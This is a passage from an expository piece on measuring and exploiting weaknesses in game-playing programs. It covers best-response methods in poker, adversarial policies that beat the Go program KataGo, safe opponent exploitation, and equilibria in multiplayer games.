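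## How is exploitability measured when the worst opponent cannot be computed?

In a game as large as no-limit hold'em, nobody can compute a program's worst opponent, but researchers can still look for opponents that beat it. If one of them wins by 500 mbb/g when the players alternate seats, the program's exploitability is at least 500 mbb/g.

Let C be any set of opponents. Then

exploitability_C(σ) = v − (min over τ in C of u(σ, τ)) ≤ exploitability(σ)

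because adding opponents to the set can only make the worst result worse. An upper limit would need a proof that covers every possible opponent, and Brown and Sandholm's bound for Libratus gives no actual number for the full game. In practice, a measured figure depends on which opponents somebody tried. It can even be negative if they all play badly.

### Exact answers in limit hold'em

A best response is easier to compute than an equilibrium because the strategy under test stays fixed. The calculation takes one pass through the game, working backwards from the end. At each information set, it weights each hand the tested player might hold by how likely that player was to reach that point with it, then picks the action with the highest average payoff. Timbers and colleagues report that this takes 30 microseconds for Leduc hold'em.

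Limit hold'em was too large for a full pass until 2011, when *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues) introduced a method that can often skip parts of the game and runs well on many processors in parallel. Researchers could then measure the exploitability of programs, such as Polaris, that they had previously compared only in matches.

Exact calculations matter because a more detailed abstraction doesn't always give a less exploitable strategy. In *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009) showed that in small poker games, the equilibrium of a finer abstraction could be much more exploitable in the real game than that of a coarser one, even when the finer abstraction allowed every strategy that the coarser one did.

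The bluffing game shows how this can happen. Suppose a designer simplifies it so that the caller can only fold and the bettor can bluff with at most half of the losing hands. Bluffs always work against this caller, so the solution is to bluff with half the losing hands, which happens to be unexploitable in the real game. Suppose the designer then refines the abstraction by letting the bettor bluff as often as they like. The solution becomes bluffing with every losing hand, which has an exploitability of 0.25 in the real game. The finer abstraction still includes the unexploitable strategy, but the solver returns the exploitable one because the simplified caller can't call.

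### Local best response

For no-limit hold'em, *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced a substitute that takes little computation, called local best response (LBR). LBR plays ordinary hands against the program under test and, like Loki, keeps a weight for every hand its opponent might hold. Loki had to estimate how its opponents played, but LBR can query the tested program for how often it would take each action with each hand. Bayes' rule then gives the exact probability of every hand, although LBR never sees the program's cards.

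When LBR has to act, it looks one action ahead. It assumes that if the opponent doesn't fold immediately, both players will check until the end. Let P be the pot, k the amount LBR must pay to call, and w its chance of winning a showdown. Calling is worth wP − (1 − w)k. For a raise of a, LBR calculates the probability f that the opponent folds, and its chance w′ of beating the hands that don't fold. The raise is worth

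fP + (1 − f)[w′(P + a) − (1 − w′)(k + a)]

LBR takes the most valuable action, or folds if none has a positive value.

Suppose the pot is 10 big blinds in the last round, nobody has bet, and LBR has a 30% chance of winning. Checking is worth 3 big blinds. If the opponent would fold to a bet of 10 big blinds 70% of the time, and LBR would beat only 10% of the remaining hands, betting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 10) = 4.9 big blinds, so LBR bluffs.

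LBR follows the rules of poker and sees only its own cards, so on average it can't win more than a true best response, and it may win much less. A program that always calls loses 50 big blinds per hand to its best response when both players start with 200 big blinds. The best response waits for all the shared cards and goes all-in whenever it is more likely than not to win. LBR goes all-in as soon as it is ahead, which wins only about 34 big blinds per hand. When Lisý and Bowling stopped it from betting in the first two rounds, it won 49.

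They then tested programs from the annual competition, including Slumbot and Act1, which came second and third in 2016. The table gives LBR's winnings in mbb/g for different sets of allowed actions. The last column is for a program that distinguishes every hand but considers only two bet sizes, the size of the pot and all-in.

| Actions allowed to LBR | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot | Act1 | No card abstraction |
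|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call | 721 | 522 | 407 | −424 |
| Two bet sizes, last two rounds | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| 56 bet sizes, all rounds | 574 | 763 | 2,429 | 1,607 |
| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

Every competition program tested was exploitable for more than 3,180 mbb/g, even after allowing for sampling error. That is over four times the 750 mbb/g that a player loses by folding every hand. Yet less than 24 mbb/g separated the top three programs of 2016 in direct play. They all used similar methods, and presumably none was built to find this kind of weakness in the others.

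Most of the weakness came from grouping hands together. LBR won 4,789 mbb/g from Hyperborean 2014 using only bet sizes already in the program's abstraction, so rounding other bets to those sizes can't explain the loss. The program without card abstraction was instead weak against bet sizes outside its abstraction. LBR couldn't beat it using only the two bet sizes in that abstraction, but won 2,403 mbb/g with the full range of sizes.

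Act1 had the lowest figure of the competition programs, although Slumbot had beaten it in direct play. Lisý and Bowling call Act1 the least exploitable program in their experiments. But both programs' figures are lower limits, and LBR may have missed more of Act1's mistakes than of Slumbot's, so we can't tell from them which program is less exploitable.

LBR certainly missed mistakes elsewhere. A full best response that used only the two known bet sizes would have won 90 mbb/g from the program without card abstraction, while LBR lost 536 mbb/g with the same choices. More options could also make LBR do worse. Against Hyperborean 2014, it won 721 mbb/g when it could only fold or call, but 574 mbb/g when it could choose from 56 bet sizes in every round, because it then bet too much too early.

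LBR was also the partial search that found no way to beat DeepStack. DeepStack therefore seems to lack the large, simple weaknesses that LBR found in the competition programs, but it could still be exploitable in ways that take more than one step of planning to find.

### Learned and depth-limited opponents

LBR works only for poker. Timbers and colleagues developed approximate best response (ABR), which replaces LBR's poker-specific assumptions with a neural network trained to beat the program under test. Because that program doesn't change, ordinary reinforcement learning can train the network. ABR also searches ahead, sampling the program's hidden cards with the exact probabilities implied by its strategy.

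Both methods can underestimate exploitability. Timbers and colleagues compared them on simple hold'em strategies whose exploitability they could calculate. Against a player who always calls, LBR won 99% of the maximum and ABR only 69%. LBR assumes there will be no more betting, which is almost exactly right for such a player. Against a player who acts at random, ABR won 99% and LBR 65%.

ABR is also slow. On Leduc hold'em it took 150 seconds, five million times as long as the exact calculation. Its failures are hard to interpret. Timbers and colleagues trained their own copy of AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing itself, and ran ABR against it in chess. ABR beat a version from early in training but not later ones. They think ABR had nothing to learn from against the later versions because it never won any games against them at first.

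Exploitability is also hard to measure for programs that search during play, because their strategy at one decision can depend on earlier searches. *Student of Games* (2021), which describes a program for games with and without hidden information, handles this by sampling. It fixes a random seed, runs the search at every publicly distinguishable situation, and joins the results into one complete strategy. It repeats this with other seeds and calculates the exploitability of each strategy. If the highest and lowest figures are close, they give a good estimate for the program as a whole. This method requires a small game, such as Leduc hold'em.

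*Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (Milec, Kubíček and Lisý, 2021) describes a method that looks several actions ahead using the tested program's real strategy, then assumes that the program plays perfectly after that. This assumption is pessimistic, but if the estimates of perfect play are accurate, the method never does worse than the value of the game, so it can't produce a result like LBR's loss of 536 mbb/g.

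The method won 1,774 mbb/g against a newer version of Slumbot than the one in the 2016 tests, compared with 1,388 for LBR and 1,259 for ABR. The highest of these is the best lower bound on Slumbot's exploitability, which is probably at least 1,600 mbb/g after allowing for sampling error. Testing with ABR alone would have made Slumbot look considerably less exploitable.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

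Exact exploitability is almost useless in Go and chess because a single hidden weakness can make even a strong program maximally exploitable. A more useful measure is how hard it is to find an opponent that beats the program.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an "adversary" by having it play unchanging copies of KataGo, starting with weak early versions and moving to stronger ones as it improved. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and when it searched ahead, it used KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies.

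The first adversary learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the rules for computer Go. Its training used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. When Wang and colleagues forbade such passes, this adversary lost all 1,000 games.

Wang and colleagues then trained another adversary against the patched program. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture. This adversary won 97% of games against KataGo with 4,096 steps of search per move, a setting they estimate is much stronger than the best humans. It still won 72% when KataGo used ten million steps per move, which can take over an hour.

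The adversary loses to amateurs. One of its creators, a Go expert, learned its method from its games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. Enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before.

KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but more training brought it back to a 47% win rate at 4,096 steps. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined this defence and two others:

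- **More training on known attacks.** A new adversary beat the version of KataGo from December 2023 in 91% of games at 512 steps, using a different trick in which KataGo gave away two stones. The developer added examples of the latest attacks, but another adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even at 65,536 steps.
- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** After nine rounds, the defended program lost only a few percent of games to the adversaries it had trained against. A fresh adversary beat it in 81% of games at 512 steps, with less than 5% of the program's training compute. At 4,096 steps, that adversary won only 4%.
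- **A different kind of neural network.** Tseng and colleagues trained a new program based on a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the convolutional networks that most Go programs use. An adversary won 78% of games against it with another ring attack.

These defences made KataGo harder to beat, and blocking any one known attack was easy. But as of 2024, none of the defences protected it from new adversaries. The programs seemed to learn each variation of the ring attack separately, whereas a human who understands the attack can easily avoid its variations.

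### Exact tests of learning methods

Wang et al. and Tseng et al. suggested that other training methods might produce fewer such weaknesses. One candidate was policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which builds a collection of strategies. In each round, it finds the best mixture of the strategies in the collection, then adds a new strategy trained to beat that mixture. Another candidate was the method used to train DeepNash, the Stratego program.

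Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) tested both in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, though not on Go. They wrote fast code to calculate exact exploitability in five games, including versions of tic-tac-toe in which players can't see each other's moves. Each game has 6 million to 27 million information sets, far more than Leduc hold'em but few enough for the calculation to finish in under two minutes.

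The study compared seven methods over 7,000 training runs. Three general-purpose "policy gradient" methods, which make actions that led to good results more likely, produced the least exploitable strategies overall. Many researchers had considered such methods unsuitable for games with hidden information, because simple self-play tends to cycle. But the versions tested also reward randomness and limit how much the strategy changes at once, much as Ataraxos did during training. PSRO and a method based on CFR did much worse, and DeepNash's method sometimes came close but usually fell behind.

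Rudolph and colleagues expected this result, so they published every run to let readers check whether they had tuned the competing methods fairly. They caution that four of the five games are similar, that they tested only one version of each competing approach, and that longer training might change the ranking. Still, this is better evidence than match results, because the calculation includes every possible opponent. It gives some reason to doubt that switching to PSRO would fix KataGo, though the games are much smaller than Go and work differently.

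### Unexploited by whom?

Suppose testers could show that no opponent in a set C wins more than 10 mbb/g from a program. The same limit would apply to anyone who picks an opponent from C at random before each hand, because an average can't exceed the largest value in it. But it wouldn't apply to someone who combines the tactics of several members within a hand. Vexbot's method against PsOpti lost money on the flop and won back more than that in the last round. Testers who measured only flop results would have counted the flop play as a mistake.

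Testers also rarely find the best opponent in C. LBR won less from Hyperborean 2014 with 56 bet sizes available than when it could only fold or call, even though it could have played exactly the same way. So it is usually too strong to claim that no opponent in C can exploit a program. The evidence supports only the claim that a particular search of C, with a particular amount of computing, found none.

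A failed search is still useful because it rules out the weaknesses it would have found, and a search that succeeds only after enormous effort suggests that casual opponents won't find the same weakness. But an attack that is hard to discover can be easy to copy. Training the ring adversary took 14% as much computing as training KataGo, but afterwards a human could use the attack without any computing. A developer who defends only against opponents with little computing power is also assuming that nobody with more will publish what they find.

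PSRO comes from an older algorithm, double oracle, which avoids the dependence on C by computing exact best responses. In each round, double oracle finds a mixture that no opponent in its current collection can exploit, computes the best response to it, and adds that response to the collection. If even the best response can't win, no opponent can exploit the mixture. The repeated defence of KataGo had a similar structure, but its adversaries were only the best that training could find, so a better one may exist even when such an adversary fails to win.

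A proof that covers every opponent in C would avoid that uncertainty, even if C left out some opponents. Logical inductors have such a guarantee for beliefs, where C includes only traders that a computer can run efficiently.

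## How much can be won from a weak opponent without becoming exploitable?

In the bluffing game, bluffing with half the losing hands earns the bettor 0.75 however the opponent responds. Against someone who always calls, never bluffing would earn 1. A bettor who suspects this weakness could bluff with a fraction 1/2 − d of the losing hands. That earns 0.75 + d/2 if the opponent does always call, but only 0.75 − d/2 if the opponent always folds, so the possible gain equals the possible loss.

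Suppose the bettor thinks the opponent is an always-caller with probability p, and is otherwise a hostile player who knows the bettor's strategy and makes the best response to it. The bettor's expected payoff is

p(0.75 + d/2) + (1 − p)(0.75 − d/2) = 0.75 + (2p − 1)d/2

The best choice is d = 0 if p is below 1/2, and the largest possible d, which means never bluffing, if p is above 1/2. The best bluffing rate therefore jumps from 1/2 to 0 at p = 1/2, and an intermediate rate is never better than both extremes.

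Compromise does help in larger games, because some changes of strategy give up less against a perfect opponent than others. Milec and colleagues give an example from tic-tac-toe in *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*. The first player can secure a draw by opening in the centre or in a corner. If the opponent tends to misplay against a corner opening, the player should choose it whenever p, the probability of facing that opponent rather than a perfect one, is above zero, since it still secures a draw. A move that beats this opponent but loses to a perfect one is better than a certain draw only if p is above 1/2.

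The bluffing game shows the same effect if it has two situations instead of one. Suppose half the hands use red cards and half use blue, and the opponent always calls with red cards but calls three-quarters of the time with blue. Never bluffing with red cards adds 0.125 to the bettor's average and puts 0.125 at risk. Never bluffing with blue cards also puts 0.125 at risk but adds only 0.0625. The bettor should make the first change when p passes 1/2 and the second when p passes 2/3. Real poker has so many situations that these steps merge into a curve of winnings against exploitability. The curve is steepest at the start because the changes that add the most for the amount put at risk come first.

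### Restricted Nash response

*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) turned this calculation into a method for full-sized poker. The method starts with a model of the opponent and a chosen probability p. It then sets up a modified game in which, on each hand, the opponent has to follow the model with probability p and can otherwise play freely, without the player knowing which. An equilibrium-finding algorithm such as CFR solves this game, and the player's half of the solution is called a restricted Nash response. At p = 0 it is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and at p = 1 it is a best response to the model. For values in between, no other strategy wins more from the modelled opponent without being more exploitable.

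The free opponent has to be able to react to the player's strategy. Suppose the bettor in the bluffing game instead assumed that the opponent was an always-caller with probability p and otherwise played the equilibrium strategy. Any p above zero would push the overall calling rate above 1/2, so the bettor would stop bluffing altogether.

A short argument limits how exploitable the result can be. Let G be the gain, meaning how much the strategy earns above the value of the game against the model, and let E be its exploitability. The method maximises pG − (1 − p)E. An equilibrium strategy has E = 0 and a G of at least zero, so the maximum can't be negative. Therefore

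E ≤ G × p/(1 − p)

In 2021, Milec and colleagues proved a version of this bound for a method that looks only a few actions ahead, adding terms for errors in the method's estimates. At p = 1/2, exploitability can be no larger than the gain. The original bluffing game can reach that limit, with both equal to d/2.

The trade-off was much better in Leduc hold'em, where Milec and colleagues tested their method against opponents made by stopping CFR after a few rounds. At p = 1/2, the method's exploitability was rarely as much as a tenth of its gain. They also calculated the most that any equilibrium strategy could win from each opponent, which is the limit for a player who accepts no risk on any hand. Their method could win more than twice that amount while remaining almost unexploitable. Against a player who acted at random, the best equilibrium strategy won only 33% of what a best response would.

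*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* reports a similar advantage in two-player Texas hold'em, where restricted Nash responses were far more robust than best responses but still exploited the opponent. A full no-limit game is too large to solve this way all at once, so a program has to compute its response during the hand, as Libratus and DeepStack did. But Milec and colleagues found that the usual methods for safe subgame solving can misjudge the risk. Those methods aim to keep a new strategy from being worse than the old one, whereas an exploiting strategy is deliberately worse, and the program must calculate exactly how much. In one small example, the true loss to an opponent free to play any strategy was 3 units, but one standard method estimated 3.5 and another estimated 2. Their remedy is to keep every part of the game that the program has already solved during the hand, which is practical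 for poker but not for long games such as Stratego.

Using a single p also assumes that every part of the model is equally reliable. After a few hundred hands, a program may have seen an opponent's opening action hundreds of times but a re-raise in the last round only once. In *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (2009), Johanson and Bowling gave each of the opponent's decisions its own p, based on how far the data for that decision could be trusted. The resulting strategy, called a data-biased response, can exploit habits the program has seen often without relying on guesses about the rest of the opponent's play.

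### Modelling departures from equilibrium

Ganzfried and Sandholm (2011), in *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, dealt with scarce data by assuming that an unknown opponent plays roughly an equilibrium strategy. Their program for limit hold'em starts with counts equivalent to five hands of equilibrium play in every betting situation. If an equilibrium player would raise 50% of the time in some situation, and the opponent has raised three times out of ten, the program estimates the opponent's raising frequency as (2.5 + 3)/(5 + 10), or about 37%.

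This frequency doesn't reveal which hands the opponent raises with. The program assumes they are the strongest ones, so it starts with the hands an equilibrium player would raise with and removes the weakest until the total matches the observed frequency. Unlike Johanson and Bowling's method, it can therefore build a model without seeing the opponent's cards.

The program plays an equilibrium strategy for the first 1,000 hands of a 3,000-hand match. After that it plays a best response to its model of the opponent, which it updates every 50 hands. Ganzfried and Sandholm tested it against three of the weakest programs from the annual competitions. It won 807, 1,156 and 1,054 mbb/g, compared with 636, 665 and 552 for an equilibrium strategy alone.

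The program did less well at first against a player who always raised. On the 1,006th hand, it held nothing better than a ten but kept raising in the last round, because it predicted that the opponent would fold weak hands, as an equilibrium player would. The equilibrium strategy had hardly ever raised that often in the first 1,000 hands, so the program had little evidence of how this opponent would respond. Its win rate fell for several hundred hands before it learned that this opponent would not fold.

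Nothing limits how exploitable a best response to a model of the opponent can be, and Ganzfried and Sandholm acknowledged that a strong opponent might exploit the program heavily. They suggested monitoring the program's win rate and returning to equilibrium play when the rate was too low.

### Risking only gifts

One idea for exploiting an opponent without risking the guarantee over a whole match is to gamble only past winnings. Suppose a player is $50 ahead after 50 rounds of a game with a value of zero, and then plays strategies that risk at most $1 per round for another 50 rounds. Ganzfried and Sandholm pointed out that this isn't safe, because the opponent may have been playing perfectly all along and the $50 may have been luck. They concluded in 2011 that no player could deviate from equilibrium to exploit an opponent and still guarantee the value of the game.

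They later disproved this themselves, as Jeary and Turrini (2023) recount in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*. The solution was to count the opponent's mistakes instead of the money won. An opponent gives a "gift" by playing a strategy that isn't a best response to some equilibrium strategy of the player, because that equilibrium strategy then earns more than the value of the game. The player keeps a budget k, which starts at zero and changes after every hand:

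new k = k + u(σ, τ) − v

Here σ is the strategy the player has just used, and v is the value of the game. The imaginary opponent τ does what the real opponent was seen to do with the cards it turned out to hold, and plays perfectly against σ in every situation the player didn't see.

The caller in the bluffing game can use this rule. The game is worth 0.25 to the caller, who starts by calling half the time. Suppose the bettor checks with the winning hand. A bettor who always does that can earn at most 0.5, which leaves the caller 0.5. This is 0.25 more than the game's value, so k rises by 0.25. The caller now has just enough to try folding to every bet on the next hand, a strategy with an exploitability of 0.25. If the bettor bets on that hand, k falls back to zero and the caller has to return to calling half the time. If the bettor checks a losing hand, passing up a bluff that would have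 worked, k rises to 0.5.

The budget k can't become negative as long as the player's exploitability never exceeds it. The rule ensures that k is, on average, no greater than the player's total expected winnings above the value of the game. Those winnings therefore can't be negative, so the player secures the value of the game over the match. Lucky cards don't affect this result, because k depends on expected payoffs instead of actual ones.

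Jeary and Turrini describe several ways to use the budget k. One, called "risk what you've won in expectation", plays the most profitable strategy that k allows on every hand. Another plays an equilibrium strategy until k is large enough to cover a full best response, and a third saves the budget for the end of the match. An older method by McCracken and Bowling also adds a small allowance to the budget each round, even without any gifts. The allowance shrinks so that its average approaches zero, which makes the method safe only over an infinitely long match.

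The always-caller in the bluffing game never gives a gift, because the equilibrium bettor earns 0.75 against every caller. A bettor who risked only gifts would have to keep bluffing half the time and never collect the extra 0.25. The twelve Leduc opponents that Caen and colleagues built for StratFormer should also give almost no gifts, since they differ from equilibrium only where it mixes between actions. Some of them are highly exploitable, but winning much from them requires taking a real risk.

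### Starting from an approximate equilibrium

These methods need an exact equilibrium strategy, which nobody has for a game as large as no-limit hold'em. Jeary and Turrini replaced the value of the game with the worst-case payoff of whatever strategy the player starts with. Their method guarantees that the player's average won't fall below that payoff.

A player who accepts a lower guarantee has a larger budget for risk. Suppose a bettor starts by bluffing with 40% of losing hands, which guarantees only 0.70. This strategy earns 0.80 against an always-caller, so if the opponent calls a bet, the budget rises by 0.10. The bettor can then cut the bluffing rate to 20% for the next hand. The same call would not have raised the budget of a bettor who started with the exact equilibrium strategy.

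Jeary and Turrini tested their methods on larger versions of Kuhn poker, in matches of 1,000 hands. The table gives results for "risk what you've won in expectation" with a six-card deck, in units per hand. One opponent acted at random for the whole match, and the other acted at random for 100 hands and then played a best response for the remaining 900. The exploiting player sat in the first seat, where even perfect play loses on average.

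| Starting strategy | Guaranteed average | Random opponent: unchanged | Random opponent: exploiting | Switching opponent: unchanged | Switching opponent: exploiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly exact equilibrium | −0.061 | 0.141 | 0.270 | −0.041 | −0.035 |
| Equilibrium of a three-card game | −0.098 | 0.036 | 0.481 | −0.085 | −0.047 |

The cruder starting strategy won much more from the random opponent, probably because its lower guarantee left it a larger budget. It did worse than the nearly exact one against the opponent who switched, but still finished well above its guarantee. The proof covers every opponent, but it only guarantees doing no worse than the starting strategy, which is of little use if that strategy is bad.

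### Recent exploiting agents

Milec and colleagues' 2021 depth-limited method assumed that the opponent would play perfectly after the last action the method considered, so it missed any later mistakes. They removed this assumption in *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025). When the program stops looking ahead, the player chooses from a small portfolio of complete strategies. The modelled opponent continues to follow the model, while the free opponent also chooses from a portfolio.

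They tried this on a tiny version of Battleships in which each player hides one ship in a grid of four squares. The opponent always shot at the top-left square last, so hiding the ship there guaranteed a win. The older method had to look three of the opponent's moves ahead to find this, while the new one had to look only one ahead. In Leduc hold'em, they tested an opponent who only checked or folded in the first round. In the second round, it bet whenever it could and folded once raising was no longer allowed. The new method won 4.2 units from this opponent, compared with 1 for the older method. Against 1,000 randomly generated opponents, the improvement was much smaller, from 2.48 to 2.54.

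Milec and colleagues proved that an idealised version computes an exact restricted Nash response, which would give it the bound on exploitability described above. But its portfolios would have to include every pure strategy that isn't dominated by another, and they estimate that even a mid-sized game of Battleships would require about 10²⁵ strategies. In the Leduc tests, the player had a portfolio of two strategies, and the program could not produce an unexploitable strategy at any setting of p. The practical version's exploitability therefore has to be measured, which is possible in Leduc but not in large games.

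StratFormer and AlphaExploitem learn to exploit opponents without solving a modified game. Both use a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, to process earlier hands. Caen and colleagues trained StratFormer to imitate a mixture of equilibrium play and best responses, giving the best response more weight when the opponent was more exploitable. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained their agent by reinforcement learning against earlier versions of itself and a set of simple, badly flawed players.

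The table shows average winnings in big blinds per hand of Leduc hold'em. The rows can't be compared with each other because the opponents have different kinds of flaws.

| Agent and opponents | Equilibrium strategy | Agent | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| StratFormer, 12 new opponents | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| AlphaExploitem, 8 opponents from training | 0.41 | 1.10 | 1.53 |
| AlphaExploitem, 12 new opponents | 0.53 | 1.16 | 1.92 |

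StratFormer won less than a quarter of what was available. Nearly two-thirds of its total gain came from a single opponent who raised wildly, and it did worse than the equilibrium strategy against four of the twelve opponents. Against one of those four, a player who called slightly too often, it lost an extra 0.17 big blinds per hand, perhaps because it bluffed too much.

AlphaExploitem did better, and another test suggests that it adapts to its opponents. When Murgoci and colleagues hid the earlier hands from the trained agent, its winnings fell to 0.54 against the familiar opponents and 0.52 against the new ones.

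Neither agent has been proven safe, and the evidence that they are safe is weak. Both lose little to an equilibrium strategy: StratFormer does 0.05 big blinds per hand worse than an equilibrium player would, and AlphaExploitem comes close to breaking even. But when equilibrium play mixes several actions, an agent can mix them in the wrong proportions and lose nothing to an equilibrium opponent. Those are the decisions an exploiting agent is most likely to change. Leduc is small enough to compute exact best responses, which would measure the worst case directly, but the papers don't report it for either agent.

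### Opponents who feign weakness

An opponent may play badly on purpose until the player adapts, then exploit the adaptation. Ganzfried and Sandholm call this the "get-taught-and-exploited" problem. In the bluffing game, a caller can call every bet from the equilibrium bettor for a thousand hands without losing anything on average. Once the bettor stops bluffing in response, the caller can start folding and win an extra 0.25 per hand until the bettor notices. But the caller loses 0.25 for each hand they keep calling after the bettor changes strategy, so they have to spot the change quickly.

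With a restricted Nash response, a trickster can't win more per hand than the strategy's exploitability, but the loss can continue for as long as the program trusts its model. Risking only gifts prevents a loss over the match as a whole, even against a trickster who knows the method, because the player risks only what the opponent has already given up through mistakes. But the player then can't exploit an apparent weakness that has produced no gifts, so it also forgoes the profit from a genuine always-caller, who looks exactly the same as the trickster.

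Monitoring the win rate, as Ganzfried and Sandholm suggested, is slow. At the usual standard deviation of 5,000 mbb per hand in heads-up limit hold'em, it takes about 1,100 hands to distinguish a loss of 250 mbb/g from bad luck with 95% confidence. By then the player would have lost about 270 big blinds.

The opponent in Jeary and Turrini's tests that switches after 100 hands is a mild version of a trickster, because it loses a lot by playing at random before the switch. The timing of the exploitation still mattered. In a version of Kuhn poker with four bet sizes, a player that started from a nearly exact equilibrium and saved its budget for the end of the match lost 0.029 units per hand to this opponent, compared with 0.018 without any exploitation.

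The newer agents haven't been tested against opponents that adapt to their play. Caen and colleagues leave opponents who change strategy during a match for future work. Murgoci and colleagues included one such opponent in Kuhn poker, but it switched every 50 hands between reckless betting and constant passing and folding, regardless of what AlphaExploitem did.

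## What is left of the guarantee with more than two players?

Von Neumann's minimax theorem covers two players with exactly opposed interests. It no longer holds with a third player, even if the players only win money from each other.

### A lone dissenter pays

Three players each pick heads or tails at the same time. If all three picks match, nobody pays. Otherwise, the player who differs from the other two pays 1 to each of them. Ge, Wang and colleagues study the same game at half these stakes in *Securing Equal Share* (2024).

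In one equilibrium, everyone flips a coin. A player who picks heads then gets 0 if the other two both pick heads (a quarter of the time), loses 2 if they both pick tails (a quarter of the time), and wins 1 if they pick one of each (half the time). Heads therefore averages 0, and so does tails, so nobody gains by changing strategy alone. Everyone picking heads is another equilibrium, because a player who switches to tails alone loses 2. Everyone picking tails is an equilibrium for the same reason.

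Now suppose one player flips a coin while the other two always pick heads. The coin-flipper is the dissenter half the time and loses 1 per round on average. All three play equilibrium strategies, but from different equilibria. A player who always picks heads can lose even more, 2 every round, against two players who always pick tails. This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

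The two opponents can also hurt the coin-flipper without losing anything themselves. If only one of them switches from flipping a coin to always picking heads, all three players still average 0. If the second switches too, the two opponents each gain 0.5 per round on average. An equilibrium only rules out gains from a player changing strategy alone, so it doesn't protect a player when two opponents change at once, even if they never agreed to.

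A coin flip is still the safest strategy, since any bias would lose more against two opponents who both pick the less likely side. But the coin flip guarantees only −1 on average. If the opponents commit to their strategies first and randomise independently, the player always has a reply worth at least 0. The two sides of von Neumann's formula are therefore −1 and 0, even with mixed strategies.

A player in six-player poker can also guarantee a minimum average result. With the usual blinds, folding every hand loses an average of 250 mbb/g, so the best guarantee is an average loss of between zero and 250 mbb/g.

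### Three-player Kuhn poker

*A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker* (Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant, 2013) derives a family of equilibria for the game. Within this family, one player can shift winnings from one opponent to the other without leaving equilibrium.

The heads-or-tails game roughly illustrates this. If one player picks heads and another picks tails, the third wins 1 either way but decides which of the others pays. This isn't an equilibrium, because the first two would want to switch. In three-player Kuhn poker, a player can have this kind of power even in equilibrium.

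*Full street simplified three player Kuhn poker* (2017) reports similar transfers in a simpler version of the game, where a player loses nothing by making them. It also reports that different equilibria give the players different expected profits. The game therefore has no single value to measure exploitability against.

It isn't obvious which equilibrium a program should play. The program in *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) plays the one with the best worst-case payoff in a family of equilibria, assuming that the other two players also play equilibria from that family. Equilibria are also hard to find. Ganzfried (2025), in *Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, solved three-player Kuhn poker quickly after removing dominated actions, but only one of the methods in a standard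 software package could solve it. For large games, according to *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026), exact methods don't scale, and the methods that do scale aren't guaranteed to converge.

CFR belongs to the second group. With three or more players, it leads only to a coarse correlated equilibrium, which can include bad moves. Gibson proved that it also stops making some mistakes at individual decisions if, among other conditions, the opponents reach those decisions often enough for it to keep learning. In ordinary Kuhn poker, calling a bet with the 1 always loses, and folding the 3 is always wrong. Once players stop doing either, the first player shouldn't bet with the 2, because only the 3 will call. CFR can eliminate all three mistakes, including betting with the 2, which is a mistake only if the opponent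 plays sensibly.

The average strategy may be worse than the strategies it averages. Suppose two players each get 1 if both choose A or both choose B, and nothing if they don't match. Either can instead take a guaranteed 0.6. If they alternate between A and B together, neither has any regret. Yet the average strategy, half A and half B, earns at most 0.5 against anyone, which is always worse than taking the 0.6. Gibson saw no clear reason to prefer the average with three or more players and suggested keeping only the current strategy, which halves the memory needed. A program he built with standard CFR won the three-player events of the 2012 computer poker competition, and his modified version produced an equally good strategy in a quarter of the time.

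### Pluribus

*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit hold'em. Brown and Sandholm didn't think any game-theoretic concept was clearly the right goal for such a game, so they aimed for a program that consistently beats people, including elite professionals.

Pluribus learned a blueprint by playing against copies of itself, using a sampling version of CFR and no data from human games. The training took eight days on one 64-core server, which Pluribus's developers estimate would cost about $144 to rent. Pluribus follows the blueprint in the first betting round, unless an opponent makes an unusual bet, and searches for a more detailed strategy in later rounds.

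Libratus's searches ran to the end of the hand, but that takes too much computation with six players. Stopping a search early is risky when players have hidden information. Suppose a player secretly chooses rock, paper or scissors, and the opponent then chooses without seeing the move. A program that looks one move ahead, and assumes the opponent will then play the equilibrium strategy, will calculate that all three moves are worth zero. It might then play rock every time, which loses to an opponent who switches to paper.

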